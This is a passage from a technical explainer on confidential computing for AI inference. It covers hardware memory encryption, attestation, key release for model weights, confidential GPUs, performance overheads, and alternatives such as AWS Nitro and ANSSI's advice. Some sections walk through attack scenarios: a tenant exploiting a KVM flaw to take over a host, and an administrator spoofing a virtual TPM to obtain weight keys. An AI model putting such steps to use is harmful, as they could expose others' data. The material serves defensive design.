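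Intel (2026) explains how TDX prevents the host from using guests' encryption keys. Each key has a number, and a program selects a key by putting that number into the upper bits of a memory address. Outside the special mode, the processor treats the bits that select TDX keys as reserved, so the host cannot form an address that would use a guest's key.

Intel's hardware also marks each 64-byte line of memory to show whether it belongs to a protected guest. If the host reads a protected guest's line, it gets a fixed pattern, whereas an AMD host would get ciphertext. Intel chose this to keep even the encrypted data from the host.

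Intel and AMD also handle host writes differently. On Intel servers the hardware does not check a write that covers a whole line, so a malicious or faulty host can destroy the guest's data. The write also changes the ownership mark, so the guest's next read produces an error instead of false data. On some servers Intel adds an authentication code to each line, which gives better protection against Rowhammer, a technique for flipping bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. AMD's approach prevents some guest crashes, but neither design lets the host read private memory or substitute its own data undetected if the hardware works as intended.

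### Measuring the code a guest starts with

Memory encryption would not protect the weights if the host could start the guest with a program that sent them to a thief. Reshetova and Bilbao point out that the host supplies the guest's firmware, boot software, operating system kernel and kernel start-up settings, and that the guest's owner should trust none of these until attestation has confirmed them.

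On AMD's chips the secure processor takes a measurement as it loads the guest. It uses a hash function H, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the input changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second input with the same one. As each page goes in, the measurement grows, in outline, like this:

new digest = H(old digest, page contents, page address, page type)

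The final value is the launch digest. It covers each page's address and type, so the host cannot rearrange genuine pages into a different program. The starting image is unencrypted, so it must not contain secrets. However, the host gains nothing by altering it, because any change produces a different digest.

The digest is useful only to someone who knows what it should be. A model owner who builds the guest's image can calculate the expected value. Others have to check that the image matches source code they have reviewed, because whoever builds it could add code that isn't in the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same file every time, so that the hospital, the model owner and the cloud provider can each build the image and compare results.

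The launch digest covers only the pages loaded at the start. The guest can add more memory afterwards, which the hardware does not measure. The usual solution is for each stage of the start-up to check the next before running it. The measured firmware checks the boot software, which checks the kernel, and so on up to the inference program. Cloud providers do not yet let customers verify every stage on confidential virtual machines, a gap that a later section covers.

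### A report that the host cannot forge

A running guest can request an attestation report from the hardware at any time. AMD's secure processor generates the report and signs it with a private key unique to that chip. A model owner, or a service acting on the owner's behalf, can then check the report without trusting the computer that delivered it.

| Part of the evidence | What checking it rules out |
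|---|---|
| Launch digest | A guest that started with altered code |
| Firmware versions | A processor running old firmware with known flaws |
| Security settings, including debug mode | A guest whose memory the host may inspect |
| Signature and certificates | A report written by software that imitates a chip |
| A random number chosen by the checker | An old report sent again |
| A fingerprint of the guest's public key | A host that puts its own key in place of the guest's |

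The signature is useful only if the checker knows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The chip maker therefore issues a certificate for each chip's key, and the checker follows the chain of signatures from the report up to the maker's published root certificate, so nobody at the cloud company needs to vouch for the key.

Cloud companies and chip makers run services that check attestation reports for their customers and return a simple pass. These services are convenient, but a customer who accepts the cloud company's result puts that company back into the trusted base. MITRE treats such a service as a possible adversary, because somebody could compromise or coerce it into passing evidence that should have failed.

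The processor's firmware is part of what the customer trusts, so its version matters. After the chip maker fixes a security flaw, a malicious host might reinstall the flawed version and attack that. Older AMD designs relied on the version number that the firmware reported. SEV-SNP instead derives the signing key from the version numbers and a secret fused into the chip, so each firmware version on each chip has its own key. The derivation uses one-way hash functions, so old firmware cannot compute the key of a newer version. The checker then sets a minimum version and rejects anything older. This protects against a return to firmware with known flaws, but not against flaws that nobody has reported yet.

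Debug mode lets developers look inside a protected guest while they are building it. It leaves the guest's secrets unprotected, so a policy for real workloads has to reject it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a system can decrypt the weights in a debug-mode guest, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the protected area as well.

### Releasing the key to the weights

Attestation by itself only informs somebody. It protects the weights once a service withholds their key from any guest that fails the checks. The sequence that Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline, and that NVIDIA describes in more detail for its own reference design, runs roughly as follows:

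1. The model owner encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted file wherever is convenient, including on the cloud provider's disks. The decryption key goes into a key management service.
2. The host starts a confidential virtual machine from an image that contains no secrets.
3. The guest creates a fresh pair of keys in its protected memory, one public and one private. It asks the hardware for an attestation report that includes a fingerprint of the public key.
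4. The guest sends the report and the public key to the key service. The host carries the messages but cannot usefully alter them.
5. The service, or a separate verifier, checks the signature and certificates and compares the digest, firmware versions and settings with the owner's policy.
6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights' key with the guest's public key and sends it back. Only the guest has the private key that opens it.
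7. The guest decrypts the weights inside protected memory and passes them to the GPUs, which need a protected connection and protected memory of their own.

No one receives the key to the weights during this sequence. Maintenance staff can keep all the access they need to repair hosts, but that access no longer includes the weights.

The doctor's device can use the same evidence to protect the prompt. It checks the guest's report, then encrypts the prompt with the public key that the report authenticates, so that only the guest can decrypt it. Alternatively, a key service can hold the decryption key and release it only to an approved guest. With either method, the company running the service carries the prompt but cannot read it.

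Many customers stop before this point. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) distinguishes three levels of adoption. At level 1, the customer moves a program into a confidential virtual machine and checks nothing. The hardware encrypts the memory, but the program still receives its secrets if the provider's systems mistakenly start it in an ordinary virtual machine or a malicious host does so deliberately. The consortium says this does not meet the definition of confidential computing. Level 2 releases keys only after attestation of the virtual machine. Level 3 extends the check to the application and removes remote logins and command shells, so that even the customer's engineers cannot change the guest unnoticed after it has started. The consortium regards level 3 as the baseline, although it is harder to run because engineers lose much of their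 logging.

The choice of where to run the key service can also accidentally put the operator back in the trusted set. Using the key service of the cloud company that hosts the model is easiest, but that company could bypass the service's rules and decrypt the weights. An attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account there could also decrypt them by making a small change to the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare two alternatives. The model owner can run the service on its own machines, which excludes the cloud company but requires skilled engineering and a secure connection between the two sites. Or the owner can run it inside the TEE, so that the weights' key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's conditions for the most dangerous models as effectively requiring the TEE option.

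Policies also go out of date. Suppose the model owner finds a flaw in version 4 of its inference program and replaces it with version 5, but forgets to remove version 4's digest from the approved list. An attacker who controls the host can start version 4, let it pass every check and receive the key to the weights, and then exploit the flaw.

### The KVM flaw against a confidential neighbour

The hypervisor flaw CVE-2026-99312 let a guest on an AMD server forge page-table entries and so reach any physical page on the host. Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD*, a Czech news item, reports that an attacker could read and alter data including the memory of other virtual machines. What follows is inferred from AMD's published design, not from an experiment.

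Suppose an attacker rents an ordinary virtual machine on an unpatched server where an AI company runs its model in a SEV-SNP guest. The key service has already given that guest the key to the weights. The attacker forges a page-table entry that leads to a page holding part of the weights and reads it. The processor allows the read because it does not check the ownership table when ordinary guests read memory. But it does not apply the SEV-SNP guest's memory key, so the attacker gets ciphertext. Copying the guest's private memory this way would yield about as much as stealing the encrypted weights file from a disk.

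The same read would still expose other data. The neighbour's shared pages contain network packets and disk blocks, which are safe only if the neighbour's software encrypted them first. The attacker could also read the host's own memory and that of ordinary guests in plaintext. If the AI company had put the front-end server that decrypts prompts in an ordinary virtual machine on this host, the attacker could read the prompts.

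Now the attacker tries to change the model by writing to one of the neighbour's private pages. The processor checks every write against the ownership table and denies this one because the page belongs to another guest. Forging an entry that leads to the ownership table does not help, because software cannot write to the table directly.

A write to the host's kernel should succeed, however, because the table assigns both the host's memory and the memory of ordinary guests to the hypervisor and so doesn't protect them from each other. The attacker can therefore still take over the host. With PwnEscape, iTnews reports, Yibelo's program did this by searching the host's memory for the process running its virtual machine and overwriting a saved address there, which made the host run code the attacker chose.

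At this point the tenant has become a malicious host, with the powers of a rogue administrator. The designers of SEV-SNP assumed this starting position, and the obvious next moves should fail:

- Copying the neighbour's memory with the host's own tools yields ciphertext, as it would for an administrator.
- Taking a page back from the neighbour with the special instruction gives the attacker a page of ciphertext, and the neighbour can no longer use that page normally.
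- Starting a modified copy of the inference program produces a different digest, so the key service refuses it.
- Starting the genuine program in debug mode or on outdated firmware fails the other checks.
- Sending the key service an old report from the real guest fails on the random number, and without the guest's private key the attacker could not open the reply anyway.

With a comparable flaw on an Intel server, an attacker reading the neighbour's memory should see a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext they would see on AMD. A write could destroy the neighbour's data without letting the attacker choose what the neighbour reads.

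The operator still has to fix the flaw quickly, because a malicious host can try less direct attacks, such as feeding the guest harmful inputs or inferring secrets from its behaviour. Experiments are needed to determine whether these attacks work.

### What the customer must still trust

Even with confidential computing, NVIDIA relies on the platform's operator for availability, which means keeping the machines running and connected to the network. The operator, or an intruder who has taken over the host, can switch the server off, cut its connection or refuse to start the guest. MITRE, AMD and the Linux developers all treat such attacks as out of scope. An extortionist could therefore take an AI medical assistant offline without being able to read patients' questions. A hospital that cannot tolerate the interruption needs a second provider or some other backup.

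The table compares an ordinary virtual machine with a confidential one whose owner uses attestation and an independently run key service. It reflects the designers' intentions.

| Component or party | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor, host operating system and host firmware | Trusted with all data | Trusted only to keep the service running |
| Cloud administrators and support staff | Trusted with all data | Trusted only to keep the service running |
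| Processor, its firmware and its maker | Trusted | Trusted, and now also for isolation, memory keys and honest reports |
| People with physical access to the server | Trusted | Still trusted, because the hardware stops only some physical attacks |
| Guest operating system and inference program | Trusted | Trusted, but others can check which version started |
| Key service and whoever can edit its policy | Trusted if the weights' key is kept there | Trusted, and central to the whole scheme |

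The effect on an attacker depends on the route the attacker takes:

| Attacker | Intended effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator who copies a guest's memory | Shut out | The copy contains ciphertext or a fixed pattern |
| Outsider who takes over the hypervisor with a zero-day and copies a guest's memory | Shut out | The hardware applies the same rules as to an administrator |
| Either of them using timing, access patterns or harmful inputs | Hindered | The designs block some of these methods and leave others to the guest's software |
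| Another tenant on the same server | Hindered | Memory encryption adds a barrier behind the hypervisor's |
| Somebody with physical access | Hindered | Memory chips removed from the server hold ciphertext, but AMD excludes tampering with memory traffic on a running machine |
| Somebody who exploits a bug in the inference program | Unaffected | The program handles unencrypted data inside the boundary |
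| Somebody who can change the key-release policy | Unaffected | The service releases the key to whatever the policy approves |
| Chip maker, or somebody who steals its signing keys | Unaffected | Every check ends with the maker's root certificate |
| Operator who switches the machine off | Unaffected | The host still controls power, network and scheduling |

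## Extending the protection to GPUs

When a key service releases the key to the weights, the guest decrypts them in memory that the processor protects. But to run the model, the guest must copy the weights to GPU memory, which the processor does not protect.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, points out that administrators of an ordinary host can read and change a GPU's memory through the same channel the processor uses to control the device. Administrators can also watch traffic on PCIe, the link between the processor and the GPU. Earlier researchers reconstructed neural networks by watching memory and PCIe traffic. Large models do not fit on one GPU, so engineers split them across several, which exposes the intermediate results the GPUs exchange over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. A confidential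 virtual machine with ordinary GPUs would therefore protect the weights only until the model started running.

### Two ways to protect an accelerator

One design builds a TEE into the accelerator (a GPU or another chip made for this kind of arithmetic). The chip checks its own firmware, blocks the host from accessing its memory and encrypts any data that leaves it. Graviton, a 2018 research system, did this by changing the part of a GPU that receives commands. Its developers could test it only in emulation because they couldn't modify NVIDIA's hardware. Other researchers have since designed TEEs for chips they could modify more freely, such as Graphcore's AI processors.

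The other design leaves the accelerator unmodified and attaches it to the processor's TEE, which takes control of the device and blocks the host's access to it. HIX, from 2019, did this by changing the connection between processor and GPU. It needs no new GPU, but Gu and colleagues note that it cannot stop an attacker who physically taps the PCIe link or the GPU's memory.

NVIDIA's confidential computing puts a TEE in the GPU but still depends on the CPU. The GPU must work with a confidential virtual machine running under Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. That virtual machine sends the GPU work and has full control over its configuration, so an attacker who takes over the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

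### How a confidential GPU starts

Gu and colleagues traced the sequence on an H100, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, the first with this feature:

1. Somebody switches the GPU to confidential mode. The setting takes effect only after a reset.
2. The GPU starts up in stages. Each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, so the host cannot install its own.
3. The NVIDIA driver inside the guest and the GPU agree on a shared secret. They use SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating hardware, and derive all their later encryption keys from the secret. The host carries the messages but does not learn the keys.
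4. The GPU blocks the host's access to most of its control registers and to the protected region that makes up nearly all of its memory.
5. A verifier program in the guest asks the GPU for an attestation report. NVIDIA burned a unique key into the chip at manufacture, and the signature on the report traces back to it. The report has room for 64 measurements of firmware and settings, which the verifier compares with reference values from NVIDIA. It also asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates.
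6. If everything matches, the guest can mark the GPU as ready for work.

A host that left confidential mode off would fail the check in step 5. A remote model owner needs evidence about the processor as well as the GPU. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a company service that checks both reports together. The combined check is only as reliable as the processor's report, which an attacker with stolen processor keys can forge (see a later section).

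In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) timed the two checks at about 1.2 seconds on an Intel server with an H200, another Hopper GPU. They ran the verifier on the same machine and skipped some measurements that their software did not support, so the checks would probably take longer in real use. The checks normally run once, at start-up, so they don't slow down each request.

### Moving a prompt to the GPU and back

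The GPU cannot read the guest's private memory, so the driver encrypts the doctor's question with a session key and puts the result in a staging buffer, an area of shared memory that the host can also read. A copy engine, a GPU unit that moves data, fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into the protected region. Answers return by the same steps in reverse. Each channel keeps a counter that changes with every transfer, so the GPU rejects an old message that the host resends.

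Data inside the protected region is unencrypted because the GPU has to compute on it, so the GPU protects the data by blocking outside access to the region. Once a computing unit has accessed the protected region, the hardware also stops it from using unprotected memory. This prevents a faulty program from leaving weights where the host could find them. The GPU erases the region and deletes the session keys before the host can see its memory again.

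Confidential mode also removes tools engineers use to find faults. NVIDIA's profiler can no longer trace programs running on the GPU. The usual timers stop working properly and sometimes return negative durations, because precise timings could leak information. Engineers can restore detailed tracing by putting the GPU into a debug mode, but a customer's policy should reject that mode for the same reason it rejects a guest in debug mode.

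### From Hopper to Blackwell and Rubin

The first Hopper software could give a confidential virtual machine only one GPU. A later release, Protected PCIe, allowed several but encrypted only the traffic between the CPU and the GPUs. NVIDIA left NVLink, which connects the GPUs to each other, unencrypted for speed, so anyone able to tap those links could read the intermediate results.

Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. Rubin, the third, extends the protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes one security domain that covers 72 GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the links between them. VentureBeat calls it the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across GPUs, CPUs and links. Rack-wide protection matters for the largest models, which may need more than eight GPUs.

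Gu and colleagues expected Blackwell to bring Trusted I/O, which would let a verified GPU read the guest's private memory directly, removing the need for the staging buffers. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all have to support it. Linux gained the first parts in February 2026, but Blackwell GPUs tested in June still had to use the buffers.

Confidential mode still complicates traffic between servers. On an ordinary cluster, a GPU can exchange data directly with a network card. Confidential mode blocks this on the Blackwell system in the June test, so data must pass through the CPUs at both ends. Companies often use separate servers to read prompts and to write answers, and that arrangement depends on fast transfers between them.

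### What the independent study found

NVIDIA publishes overviews of this system but few specifications. Its diagrams show security components without explaining them in detail, and most of the firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues had to piece the design together from patents, the open parts of the driver and the messages they intercepted. They could not determine which component produces the attestation report, because a talk at NVIDIA's developer conference conflicts with the company's patents.

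The researchers ran their tests on an AMD server with SEV-SNP and a single H100 attached to the guest. To measure how much the host could still see, they read the whole 16-megabyte space of control registers four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero and 0.19% returned errors. The other 1,042 locations returned nonzero values. NVIDIA needs some registers open to manage the GPU, but it does not document what most of them do, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are harmless.

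The more serious findings concern the messages that the driver exchanges with two small processors inside the GPU, one that manages the device and one that handles security tasks:

- The driver encrypts each command to the management processor but not the headers and queue positions around it. These sit in shared memory, where a malicious host can find them by scanning for a table that begins with its own address. By changing the queue positions, the host could make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands.
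- Transfers of 4,096 bytes through the management processor took noticeably longer than transfers of 256 bytes or less, so a host that timed them could learn something about their size.
- The driver signs the commands that tell the security processor to erase GPU memory but does not encrypt them, and nothing protects the signal that the erasure has finished. The host could tamper with that signal.

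None of this let the researchers read weights or prompts, and the GPU would still reject an altered command. But they could not fully check the most important path, which carries weights and prompts to the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. CUDA's main driver is closed-source. The researchers saw the driver fetch encryption keys and inferred that it encrypts what it sends, but they could not confirm this for every kind of data and rated the path's security as unknown.

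The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA. They tested older drivers and a single Hopper GPU, but not encrypted NVLink. Because the design is closed, customers have to trust NVIDIA's engineering as well as its signing keys. A flaw in the closed firmware could stay hidden for years, like the hypervisor flaws described earlier, and fewer outsiders can look for it.

### What the protection costs

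Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on one server with protection on and off and changed nothing else. The server had Intel processors with TDX and eight B200 GPUs. Both work at Confidential.ai, so they are probably not neutral about the technology, but they published bad results along with good ones:

| Workload | GPUs | Cost of protection |
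|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified serving software | 1 | 34–39% less throughput |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 | 1.7–2.8% less |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, up to 32 requests at once | 1 | Under 1% less |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), 2,048-token answers | 8 | About 3% less |
| The same model and answer length | 4 | 1.5% less |
| The same model, 256-token answers | 8 | 14.4% less |
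| Training a model of 41 billion weights | 8 | 13% more time per step |

The bad result in the first row comes mostly from software. SGLang, the program that served the model, normally prepares the next step while the GPU is still computing. In confidential mode, copying each new token back to the processor forced everything to wait. With 64 requests at once, the GPU was busy 57% of the time, down from 74%. Moving the copying to a separate thread that runs alongside the scheduling work removed nearly all of the loss, but Asad and Grunseid found that the released versions of the common serving programs did not yet include this change.

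Schambach and colleagues measured a small, eight-billion-weight Llama model on a single H200. The throughput overhead was 62.8% with one request at a time and fell to 35.0% with 64 at once. The delay before the first token rose by 38.3% for a 32-token prompt and by 11.2% for a 1,024-token prompt. The team did not use the patches that Asad and Grunseid tested, which probably explains part of the gap between the two studies.

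NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B on its HGX B300, a server of Blackwell GPUs, running patched software. The company advertises up to 98% of normal performance. In its tests, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous users. NVIDIA was measuring its own product, but its results are close to what Asad and Grunseid found on a similar system.

### Why bigger workloads lose less

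Each time the processor gives the GPU a piece of work, the encrypted command channel adds a delay of about 12 microseconds. The size of the job makes almost no difference to this delay. If n is the number of commands per step, c the extra delay for each and T the normal duration of the step, then

overhead = n × c / T

In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, Qwen3.5-9B answered eight requests at a time. The software sent about 185 commands to produce each new token, a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. At 12 microseconds of extra time per command, the overhead should be 2.2 milliseconds, or 49%, and they measured about 50%. If a larger model or a bigger batch of users stretched the step to 15 milliseconds, the same 2.2 milliseconds would add only 15%. Engineers can also reduce the number of commands. CUDA lets them record many commands as one "graph" and replay it with a single instruction,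 and sending 10 commands instead of 185 would cut the overhead on the 4.5-millisecond step to under 3%.

The amount of data crossing the link for each token barely grows with the size of the model. A model with 8 billion weights takes roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations to produce a token, and one with 70 billion weights takes about 140 billion. In both cases the GPU sends the processor little more than the token's number, which fits in four bytes. Loading the weights transfers far more data, but it happens only when the service starts. At the roughly 10 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured for encrypted copies, loading 150 gigabytes of weights would take about 15 seconds.

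Traffic between GPUs is different because it grows with the computation. Encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 11–18%. If the GPUs spend a fifth of each step exchanging data and encryption makes the exchange take 12% longer, the step takes about 2.4% longer (0.2 × 12%). Adding more users does not reduce that percentage.

The way engineers split a model across GPUs therefore affects the performance loss. When they split MiniMax-M2.7's attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, the loss rose from 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts, because longer prompts meant more traffic between GPUs. The loss for Qwen3.5-397B, whose attention layers they kept whole on each GPU, fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range.

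Short answers have a higher overhead per token for a related reason. The GPUs exchange much more data while processing the prompt than while generating the answer, so a long answer spreads the prompt's overhead over more tokens. A service that reads long patient records and replies with a sentence would have a higher overhead per token than a chatbot that writes essays.

### Who runs AI this way

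Apple gives the clearest account of using confidential GPUs for its own demanding models. Requests that need complex reasoning or tools go to Google Cloud servers with Blackwell GPUs and Intel TDX. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop attacks by privileged insiders. It keeps a tamper-evident record of every piece of Google hardware in the service and holds the keys in a separate confidential virtual machine. It requires attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. Apple also treats the host's software as part of the trusted base and promises to publish it for inspection, which is more than a normal confidential computing customer could ask of a cloud company. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026.

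Google also rents out confidential GPUs. In June 2026, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced a preview of virtual machines with Blackwell GPUs and general availability of H100s in Confidential Space, a service that lets several organisations pool data without revealing it to one another or to Google. The announcement describes the Blackwell machines' processor protection only as "AMD SEV", so customers should check whether they get SEV-SNP, which also defends against a malicious hypervisor.

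Google offers its Gemini models on customers' premises, running on Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. NVIDIA says this protects both the customer's prompts and Google's model. NVIDIA also reports that Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI use its GPUs to protect model weights on business customers' premises. Neither account identifies the models as the developer's largest.

Microsoft and Meta are harder to assess. NVIDIA lists a discussion of confidential GPUs on Microsoft Azure with Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, but does not name any Microsoft AI service that runs on them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Meta, Apple and Google among the companies that already run private AI clouds, and guesses that OpenAI and Anthropic are building them too.

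Anthropic has described confidential inference as research into protecting its weights and its users' data. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly that its largest models run on confidential GPUs. NVIDIA is marketing Confidential Bare Metal to such companies. It lets a model developer run and verify a whole dedicated server in somebody else's data centre without trusting the owner. 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates the launch to 21 October 2026.

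One likely obstacle is that AI developers use several kinds of chips. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs as well as NVIDIA's GPUs, and OpenAI has arranged to add chips from AMD and Broadcom. The article also reports that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. If a developer protected its weights on NVIDIA hardware but also ran the model on unprotected chips, a thief could steal the weights more easily from those chips.

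## The case for a trusted operator, with hardware isolation as one layer

Some security specialists recommend confidential computing but would not run sensitive work on the servers of an operator they distrust. They would choose the operator carefully, restrict what its staff can do and add hardware isolation as one defence among several. ANSSI published the fullest official statement of this position in October 2025.

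The French agency values confidential computing as an extra defence and as the only commercial hardware protection against an administrator. But it judges the technology "not secure enough" to stop a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. Such an administrator can do more than copy memory, because the host supplies much of the software the guest starts with and all the virtual devices it uses.

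### Start-up code the customer cannot check

Attestation protects a guest only if the customer can account for all the code that runs in it. ANSSI found that no cloud company let customers verify the whole start-up chain of a confidential virtual machine. It lists several gaps, which vary from one provider to another:

- The guest's first firmware comes from the provider. Customers often cannot review it, or cannot add a certificate that it would use to check the next stage.
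- Customers cannot always sign the boot software or the kernel with their own certificate.
- A physical computer records fingerprints of its start-up stages in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Cloud guests get a software imitation, a virtual TPM, whose code customers cannot review. Some providers run it outside the protected machine, next to the hypervisor.
- The checks usually stop once the kernel has started, although the program that handles the secrets starts later.

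Suppose a model owner's key service relies on a virtual TPM that runs next to the hypervisor. A rogue administrator starts the guest with an altered kernel and makes the virtual TPM report the fingerprint of the approved one. The processor's own report is genuine, because the chip is real and the first firmware is unchanged. Both reports pass the key service's checks, so it sends the key that decrypts the weights.

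Customers also bring the provider back into the trusted base when they use its other services. A guest that stores records in the provider's database, or runs the provider's monitoring agent, depends on the provider's whole environment. Some companies sell "confidential services" that they say run inside protected machines, but ANSSI points out that customers cannot meaningfully attest a service that the provider controls and many customers share, and advises treating these services with the same caution as ordinary ones.

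Engineers already know how to close the gaps in the start-up chain. Customers can do it today on bare metal, a whole rented server without the provider's hypervisor, but the work takes expert knowledge.

### A guest that must distrust its own machine

Operating systems normally trust the hardware they run on. For example, a network driver reads the length of an incoming packet from the network card and treats it as correct. In a confidential virtual machine, a malicious host can supply that length, and a false value could make a driver that doesn't check it overwrite the guest's own memory. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the guest itself performs the write.

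ANSSI therefore wants guests to treat everything from the host as hostile, including device data, the tables that describe the hardware, and interrupts (signals that make a processor pause its current work to handle an event). Software that is secure on an ordinary server may be insecure here because its developers did not expect the host to attack it. The necessary changes can slow the guest down, and cloud companies' standard images may not include them.

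Researchers have regularly found ways around hardware isolation over the past decade, and chip makers' guarantees exclude some kinds of leaks. ANSSI concludes that customers should plan for the isolation to fail, check firmware versions in every attestation report and install fixes quickly.

### No independent certificate

Governments and companies often rely on Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories test a product against published requirements called a protection profile. ANSSI has certified several trusted execution environments this way, but none that could prove to a remote customer what code it was running. No protection profile covers that ability, and no AMD, Intel or Arm confidential computing system had been evaluated under Common Criteria by October 2025. Customers depend on the manufacturers' documentation and on outside researchers who look for flaws.

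A product without a certificate may still be strong, but a hospital's security officer has no independent assessment of its strength. The closed firmware that Gu and colleagues encountered in NVIDIA's GPUs makes that assessment harder. ANSSI also concluded that confidential computing alone does not meet one of the requirements of SecNumCloud, its rulebook for cloud providers.

### Choose the operator, or become the operator

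ANSSI advises customers worried about other tenants to turn on confidential virtual machines (VMs) wherever they are available, because they make several attacks harder. It advises customers who think the provider itself may be hostile not to rely on confidential VMs, and instead to move to a provider they trust and have some control over, or to run their own hardware in a building they secure. ANSSI still encourages confidential computing on such dedicated hardware.

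Dedicated hardware prevents attackers from renting a virtual machine on the same host as the victim's, which an attack through the KVM flaw CVE-2026-99312 required. This protection holds even if the hypervisor has many undiscovered bugs, although an intruder who breaks in another way could still exploit them.

The agency also advises cloud companies to earn more trust by publishing the guest's firmware, running any virtual TPM inside the protected machine, measuring everything up to the application's files, and letting customers rebuild each component and compare the result. Customers could then check most of what they now take on trust.

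### Designing administrators out

Amazon Web Services (AWS) tries to prevent its own staff from reading customers' data. AWS states that nobody, however senior, can log in to the hosts of its Nitro System or read the memory of the virtual machines on them. Staff who maintain a server can only send it commands from a limited set. The system checks who sent each command and logs it, and no command returns customer data.

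Nitro divides the host's work among separate components. Cards with AWS's own chips manage the server, its storage and its network traffic. A security chip guards the firmware against unauthorised changes, and a small hypervisor keeps the virtual machines apart. The cards are physically separate from the main board that runs customers' programs, but according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* they usually share its enclosure, power supply and PCIe connection.

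In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design. The French edition of the report, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), concludes that the design fully supports all seven claims examined. Three of these are that employees cannot log in to a host, that no administrative command can reach customer content, and that hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service.

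The reviewers also describe how the design limits a dishonest operator. Each command needs a token that expires quickly and works only for particular machines, and quotas cap how many machines one person can affect. Engineers cannot give a single server a special patch. No emergency procedure bypasses the rules, so an insider cannot fake an emergency to avoid them. AWS accepted that a malicious operator could still interrupt some customers' service, about as much as an ordinary hardware failure would.

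All of Amazon's rented virtual machines launched since early 2018 run on Nitro. Customers get the restrictions on staff without changing their programs or checking any attestation reports.

### What an outsider takes on trust

Redford and Kuan relied mainly on interviews with Nitro's engineers and on AWS's documents. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine how AWS had built particular components. The review did not cover the hypervisor's software, the firmware, the Nitro cards or the physical security of the data centres. NCC Group does not vouch that what AWS told it was accurate or that the real system matches the design. It also gives no assurance about later changes that AWS might choose or be forced to make.

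Those later changes matter because AWS writes and signs the software on every host, so anyone who controlled that process could remove the restrictions. Redford and Kuan judged that AWS's procedures would stop even a malicious Nitro developer from adding unauthorised functions. However, they were judging the procedures as documented, and normal review did not catch the KVM flaw.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite Nitro as an example of restricted operator access but note that such restrictions may be difficult for people outside the provider to verify. In its slides, AWS (2026) points to the NCC review and to its service terms, which make the limits on operator access a legal obligation. A contract gives customers a claim if the provider breaches it, but they must first find out about the breach.

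AWS has since added a stronger kind of evidence. In June 2026 it released the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small part of the hypervisor that all access to guests' memory and processor registers must go through. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that engineers wrote it in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and formally verified it. Unlike a test, which checks only some cases, a formal proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. The engineers proved, among other things, that no unauthorised party can read or change a guest's private data.

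This partly answers the worry about hypervisor zero-days. The proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. If those assumptions hold, an error like the one in KVM cannot exist in the code that the proofs cover, which so far is the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026) report in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that they are extending the proofs to device and interrupt management. AWS has released the engine on servers with Graviton5, its own processor, and plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. An inspector could then confirm that the code is sound, but would still need a way to know that a given server is running it.

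Nitro therefore protects customers from individual Amazon employees but requires them to trust Amazon as a company. A confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel chip splits that trust between the cloud company and the chip maker, so a dishonest cloud company would need the chip maker's help, or a flaw in the chip maker's product, to break the protection.

*What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, describes a certificate authority (a body that vouches for websites' identities) that chose AWS Nitro Enclaves for its most sensitive work. It keeps its signing keys in these sealed environments, which have no storage or network access. According to the post, the authority preferred them because each enclave gets dedicated resources, which avoids many of the leaks that come from sharing a processor. The authority also protects the keys with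 separate hardware, audits who can reach the host, and builds the enclave's software reproducibly, so that breaking one layer would not expose the keys.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, mostly from government, security firms and AI companies. It defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers that a system at each level should be able to stop.

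| Level | Attackers | Independent layers of defence | Confidential computing |
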